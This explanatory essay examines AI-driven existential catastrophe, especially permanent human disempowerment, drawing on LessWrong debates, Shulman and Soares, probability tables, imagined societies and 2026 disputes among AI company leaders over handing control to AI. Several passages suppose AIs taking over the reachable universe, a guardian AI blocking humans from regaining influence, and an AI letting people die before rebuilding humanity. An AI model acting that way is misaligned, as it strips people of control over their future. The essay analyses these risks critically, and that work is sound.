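The residents of a guarded valley might live long, contented lives and still be part of an existential catastrophe, because the term covers the permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential as well as extinction. Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* summarises it, includes both the annihilation of intelligent life from Earth and a permanent, drastic reduction in its potential. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) also treats extinction as one of several ways humanity could lose its long-term potential. Civilisation could also collapse and never recover, or settle into a bad arrangement that nobody can escape, perhaps even one that its inhabitants like.

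Under these definitions, people's happiness doesn't determine whether a catastrophe has happened, because the loss is measured against what they and their descendants could have had. A civilisation confined to one planet forever might keep everything it ever owned, but it would still have lost most of its potential if it could otherwise have spread to other stars and made something good there.

### A comfortable sliver of the universe

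*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts roughly this outcome if AI development continues on its present course. In its forecast, AIs take nearly all of the about 4 billion galaxies in the reachable universe and keep humanity in great comfort on a tiny share of the rest.

The argument for expecting survivors to live comfortably is that a mature superintelligence would lack the motives people have for mistreating weaker creatures. Hens suffer in factory farms because crowding them makes eggs cheaper, and conquerors mistreated their subjects to get work or land out of them. A superintelligence would need nothing that people produce. It could also design good medicine and housing with almost no effort. Once it had set aside some matter and energy for people, it would have no reason to give them a worse life than those resources allowed.

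The AIs would still have to care slightly whether people existed. The essay compares this to how humans would probably feel about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses if saving it were safe and took very few resources. Training on human writing, or a partly successful attempt to give AIs good values, might make them care that much.

The essay counts this future as an immense loss because humanity could never get more than its small share. How much a mind can compute depends on how much matter it has, so nobody living on that share could become the equal of the AIs in charge. Once the stars have burned out and usable energy is running down, a small share would also support fewer people for less time.

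The essay argues that humanity could avoid this by waiting, perhaps for 1,000 years, until people knew how to build superintelligence without losing control of it. If each year's delay puts one part in five billion of the reachable universe out of reach, the wait would lose only about 800 of the 4 billion reachable galaxies. Humans would create most of the other dangers in that time, and the essay reasons that people who could coordinate a long pause on AI could probably coordinate against those dangers too. That seems optimistic, since watching a few chip factories is easier than preventing engineered plagues for thirty generations. Everyone alive today would also die before the wait ended, unless freezing the dead for later revival turned out to work.

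How bad it would be for people to keep only a tiny share of the reachable stars depends on how value grows with resources. Suppose AIs gave people one star out of the 4 × 10²⁰ within reach, assuming 100 billion stars per galaxy. If twice as many stars make a future twice as good, people would have lost almost all the value they could have had, and killing them all would make the outcome worse by only one part in 4 × 10²⁰. But hardly anyone would accept that a happy civilisation lasting billions of years is about as bad as everybody dying.

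Suppose instead that each doubling of energy adds the same amount of value. Going from the power humanity uses today to the whole output of the Sun takes about 44 doublings, and going from one star to all of them takes another 68. People with one star would be about two-fifths of the way from today's world to the best possible outcome. Physics doesn't determine which scale is right, and people who agree about everything the AIs will do could still disagree about this.

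### Who decides what "preserved" means?

One commenter on the essay called the future it describes a "very fragile equilibrium". If AIs valued people slightly less, people would die out, and if AIs valued people slightly more, the AIs would share real power with them.

The range between these two is wider than the comment suggests. Greenblatt thought that keeping Earth alive would probably take less than a billionth of an expanding AI's resources. An AI willing to give up anything from a billionth to a thousandth would spare people but leave them with almost nothing, and the top of that range is a million times the bottom. This outcome is less likely if AIs tend to care either a lot or not at all. The AI's slight goodwill also has to last, and even a small drift in its values could eliminate it. The essay assumes that AIs can prevent such drift indefinitely.

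Another reader cited extinct species and the treatment of Indigenous peoples as evidence that human sympathy often achieves little. Somebody replied that people do spend money on endangered species, and that a similar share of an AI's resources would be enough. The reader agreed but added that "we don't get to choose what existence means". An AI might think it had preserved humanity by keeping everybody's brain scan in storage.

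The essay's author also suggested that a stingy superintelligence might skip the scans and let everyone die. It could then rebuild humanity at a more convenient time from genetic data and internet archives, using AIs that pretended to be humans to get the first generation started. "This kills the presently living humans, but preserves the future of humanity," the author wrote. A footnote to the essay says that in the distant future humanity may include no biological humans.

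The essay is less reassuring for ordinary humans than its talk of comfort suggests, because its prediction could come true even if none of them were left.

### Families or galaxies?

Most people want their children to live, their town or church or language to carry on, and their grandchildren to be free to do something different. They have never wanted to control a galaxy. Someone with these priorities might reasonably consider a comfortable world with no influence over the rest of the universe a disappointment, but the death of everyone they know a catastrophe.

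Shulman raised this question with Soares in their 2023 discussion, after Yudkowsky had been telling podcast audiences that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everybody. Shulman thought most people cared far more about whether they, their families and their society would be killed than about who would control the universe. If AIs would probably leave people alive with a small share of the resources, he argued, saying that everyone would die could frighten listeners into supporting a cause they cared less about. He compared this to a climate activist claiming that missing the next emissions target will soon kill the human race.

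Soares agreed that he should not say "humanity will die" if he meant that people would be stuck in the solar system with primitive technology, but he did mean death. He thought that kind of survival unlikely, and every plausible future he could see for humanity after such a takeover involved what he would plainly call dying. He said the possibility of aliens one day reviving people from stored scans shouldn't stop him from warning them, any more than belief in heaven stops anyone from warning a friend about a cliff. Shulman answered that people with a small share of resources need not be confined to the solar system or to low technology, since an AI could give them more while giving up little.

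Soares's answer rebuts the charge of dishonesty, because he was reporting what he expected. But Shulman's principle still holds, and anyone who expects comfortable survival should not describe it as death. Soares also disputed that most people care mainly about pleasant lives for themselves and their loved ones. He guessed that on reflection they would realise they were mistaken about this. He offered no evidence, and many people who have reflected a lot still put their families first.

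But the value of an open future doesn't depend on galaxies. In a *New York Times* essay about handing control of the world to AI, Ezra Klein offers Americans a bargain. If they press a red button, China becomes so advanced that Americans can barely follow what is happening in science or the economy. In return, they get new medicines, cheap energy and more wealth than ever, and machines do their work. But they can never get control back. Klein says many technologists hope for a more extreme version of this deal, with AI in China's place.

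Uruguayans, like citizens of other small countries, have almost no say over what Washington or Beijing does, and few of them would call that a catastrophe. But they can replace their own government, and great powers rise and fall. Klein's button would end that rise and fall, and might eventually make replacing their own government meaningless.

### Weak influence and permanent loss

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates how much influence people have now over civilisation's direction from how likely they are to keep or regain it. The paper represents current influence with a number from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). Low current influence is a present weakness, and a low chance of keeping or regaining it is a forecast, so neither is enough to show that people have already lost their influence forever.

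Consider three imaginary societies a century from now.

In Port Ivel, AIs make 95 percent of public decisions. The city still trains human engineers and keeps a backup power grid that they can run. For one week a year, people operate the port without AI to stay in practice, even though everyone complains about the delays. Last year voters took housing policy back from the AIs, and the AIs complied.

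In Marrick, ministers overrule AIs every week and parliament holds lively debates. But Marrick closed its engineering schools ten years ago. The last people who understand the power grid are in their sixties, and the grid's next software update will remove the manual controls.

In Lower Tarn, people are rich, healthy and free to run their valley as they like. Machines own everything outside it. The valley's guardian blocks anything that might give residents influence over those machines, and it is far too strong for them to resist.

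| Society | Influence over the wider future now | Prospects of keeping or regaining it |
|---|---|---|
| Port Ivel | Low | Good |
| Marrick | High | Poor, unless it acts soon |
| Lower Tarn | None | None that residents can bring about |

Marrick is in more danger than Port Ivel, even though humans make the most decisions there, but it could still reopen the schools and cancel the update. If all remaining humans lived in places like Lower Tarn, they would be permanently disempowered, even though Lower Tarn's residents are probably happier than Port Ivel's overworked engineers.

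Permanence is hard to prove, since fifty failed attempts to change Lower Tarn's position wouldn't show that the next must fail. The paper rightly asks for an explanation of why every realistic way back has closed. Here, the explanation is the guardian. It might change its mind in a thousand years and hand over some power, but the residents could do nothing to make that happen, so the possibility is a poor substitute for influence of their own.

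The paper's measure also does not show how influence is divided among people. A world ruled by one president with an obedient army of AIs would still have a good deal of human influence, even though ordinary humans would have none.

### One forecast, two risks of doom

People who discuss AI often state a probability of "doom". Suppose Ruth and Omar agree exactly on how likely each outcome is. Ruth counts a future as doom if people die or suffer terribly. Omar uses Bostrom's definition and thinks that permanent loss of influence would waste most of humanity's potential, so he also counts futures in which people live comfortably but have permanently lost influence. They can therefore state different probabilities of doom even though they expect the same things to happen.

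| Outcome | Probability | Doom for Ruth? | Doom for Omar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| People survive in lasting misery | 5% | Yes | Yes |
| People live well but can never regain influence | 50% | No | Yes |
| People have little influence but could regain it | 15% | No | No |
| People stay in charge | 20% | No | No |
| **Total risk of doom** | | **15%** | **65%** |

A newspaper would probably describe Ruth as the optimist, though she and Omar expect exactly the same things to happen.

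They would also disagree about what to do. Training AIs to be a little kinder might move 8 percentage points from the first row to the third. That would cut Ruth's risk of doom from 15 percent to 7 but leave Omar's at 65. A treaty that kept human institutions able to take decisions back might move 30 points from the third row to the fourth, which would lower Omar's risk to 35 percent without changing Ruth's.

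The gap between the risk of extinction and the risk of existential catastrophe can be even larger in practice. In the comments on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, its author guessed at a 20 percent chance of extinction, a 2 percent chance that humanity gets a significant part of the reachable universe, and perhaps a 1 percent chance of a future warped against people's wishes. That leaves about 77 percent for comfortable disempowerment, and counting this as an existential catastrophe brings the total risk to 98 percent. Greenblatt's 25 percent chance of extinction after an AI takeover likewise counts only extinction, though people would also have lost their influence in most of the other 75 percent of cases.

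Mitchell_Porter, another LessWrong writer, says he doesn't know the odds of extinction but considers human disempowerment "all but certain" once superintelligence exists. Even if people were nominally in charge, he argues, AIs would do nearly all the thinking behind each decision. He still hopes for a good outcome, in which the ruling AIs are friendly to humans. Such AIs might help people's descendants flourish across many galaxies, and it isn't obvious that humanity would then have lost most of its potential. Anyone who thinks it would have must believe that much of a future's value comes from people making their own decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts that calling disempowerment existential involves such moral judgments.

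### Should people hand over decisions voluntarily?

In November 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies argued publicly about whether people should deliberately give up control. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, if it can do so safely. On this view, refusing becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can prevent disasters and cure diseases better than people can. Its supporters give the example that if self-driving cars are safer, people should drive much less.

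The Straits Times article *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He has also said that people will want to stay in charge of many things even if they make worse decisions. Rival executives had already begun to object. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer in exchange for all their control over the future.

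Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its report. His post, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, compares government by AI to autocracy, which its defenders have claimed since ancient times makes faster and better decisions. Amodei doubts that claim, but says that even if it were true, people should not give up self-determination for faster and better decisions. He distinguishes AI that runs society from AI that completes a task such as driving a car or designing a drug. Castro (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that this is close to what Altman says. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products.

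The distinction between delegating tasks and delegating government is sensible, but a country could lose control of its government one task at a time. Road accidents kill more than a million people a year worldwide, so insisting on human drivers might sacrifice many lives. A country that let machines drive could change the rules later if it regretted the decision. The case for self-driving cars supports delegating a great deal, but not giving up the power to reverse the decision. If the country also delegated its police, its power grid and the training of its engineers, reversing any one of these decisions might require people or equipment that the others had removed.

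AI development may be the hardest task for people to take back. Amodei wrote that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive leading models entirely on its own, but he did not say where the limit should be. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September, and that each version of Claude speeds up work on the next.

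A handover could also happen without anyone deciding to make one. In *The Silent Consensus*, an essay giving his own views, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, describes a form of gradual disempowerment in which owners stop managing their companies because human managers only slow the machines down. Ball accepts that people might benefit enormously if the machines held them in high regard. But he thinks many in the industry expect human primacy to end and rarely say so, and he objects to that expectation.

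In the lecture on which he based the essay, he defended what he called "human chauvinism", the view that people are entitled to stay in charge of a civilisation because they built it. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI* objects that his remedies, which include restricting knowledge of AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry, would leave most people with little control anyway. This is fair from the point of view of ordinary humans, who would be trusting a few officials and executives instead of machines, although those people, unlike machines, would eventually die.

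Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* makes a different complaint. It argues that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build machines that can replace people, whereas the companies consult the public, if at all, about how such machines should behave. Voters may no longer be able to refuse superintelligence by the time they have a say in governing it.

*Being Against Handoverism*, a commentary from December 2026, argues that AI companies know a handover is unpopular but have no better plan, and that the only alternative that is at least as good is not building superintelligence. It considers a proposal from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to stay in control by using well-behaved AIs to monitor the others and keep any misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. Barak does not think this will succeed at the current pace. It would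 require limiting how fast AI improves, and he says he does not know a good way to do that.
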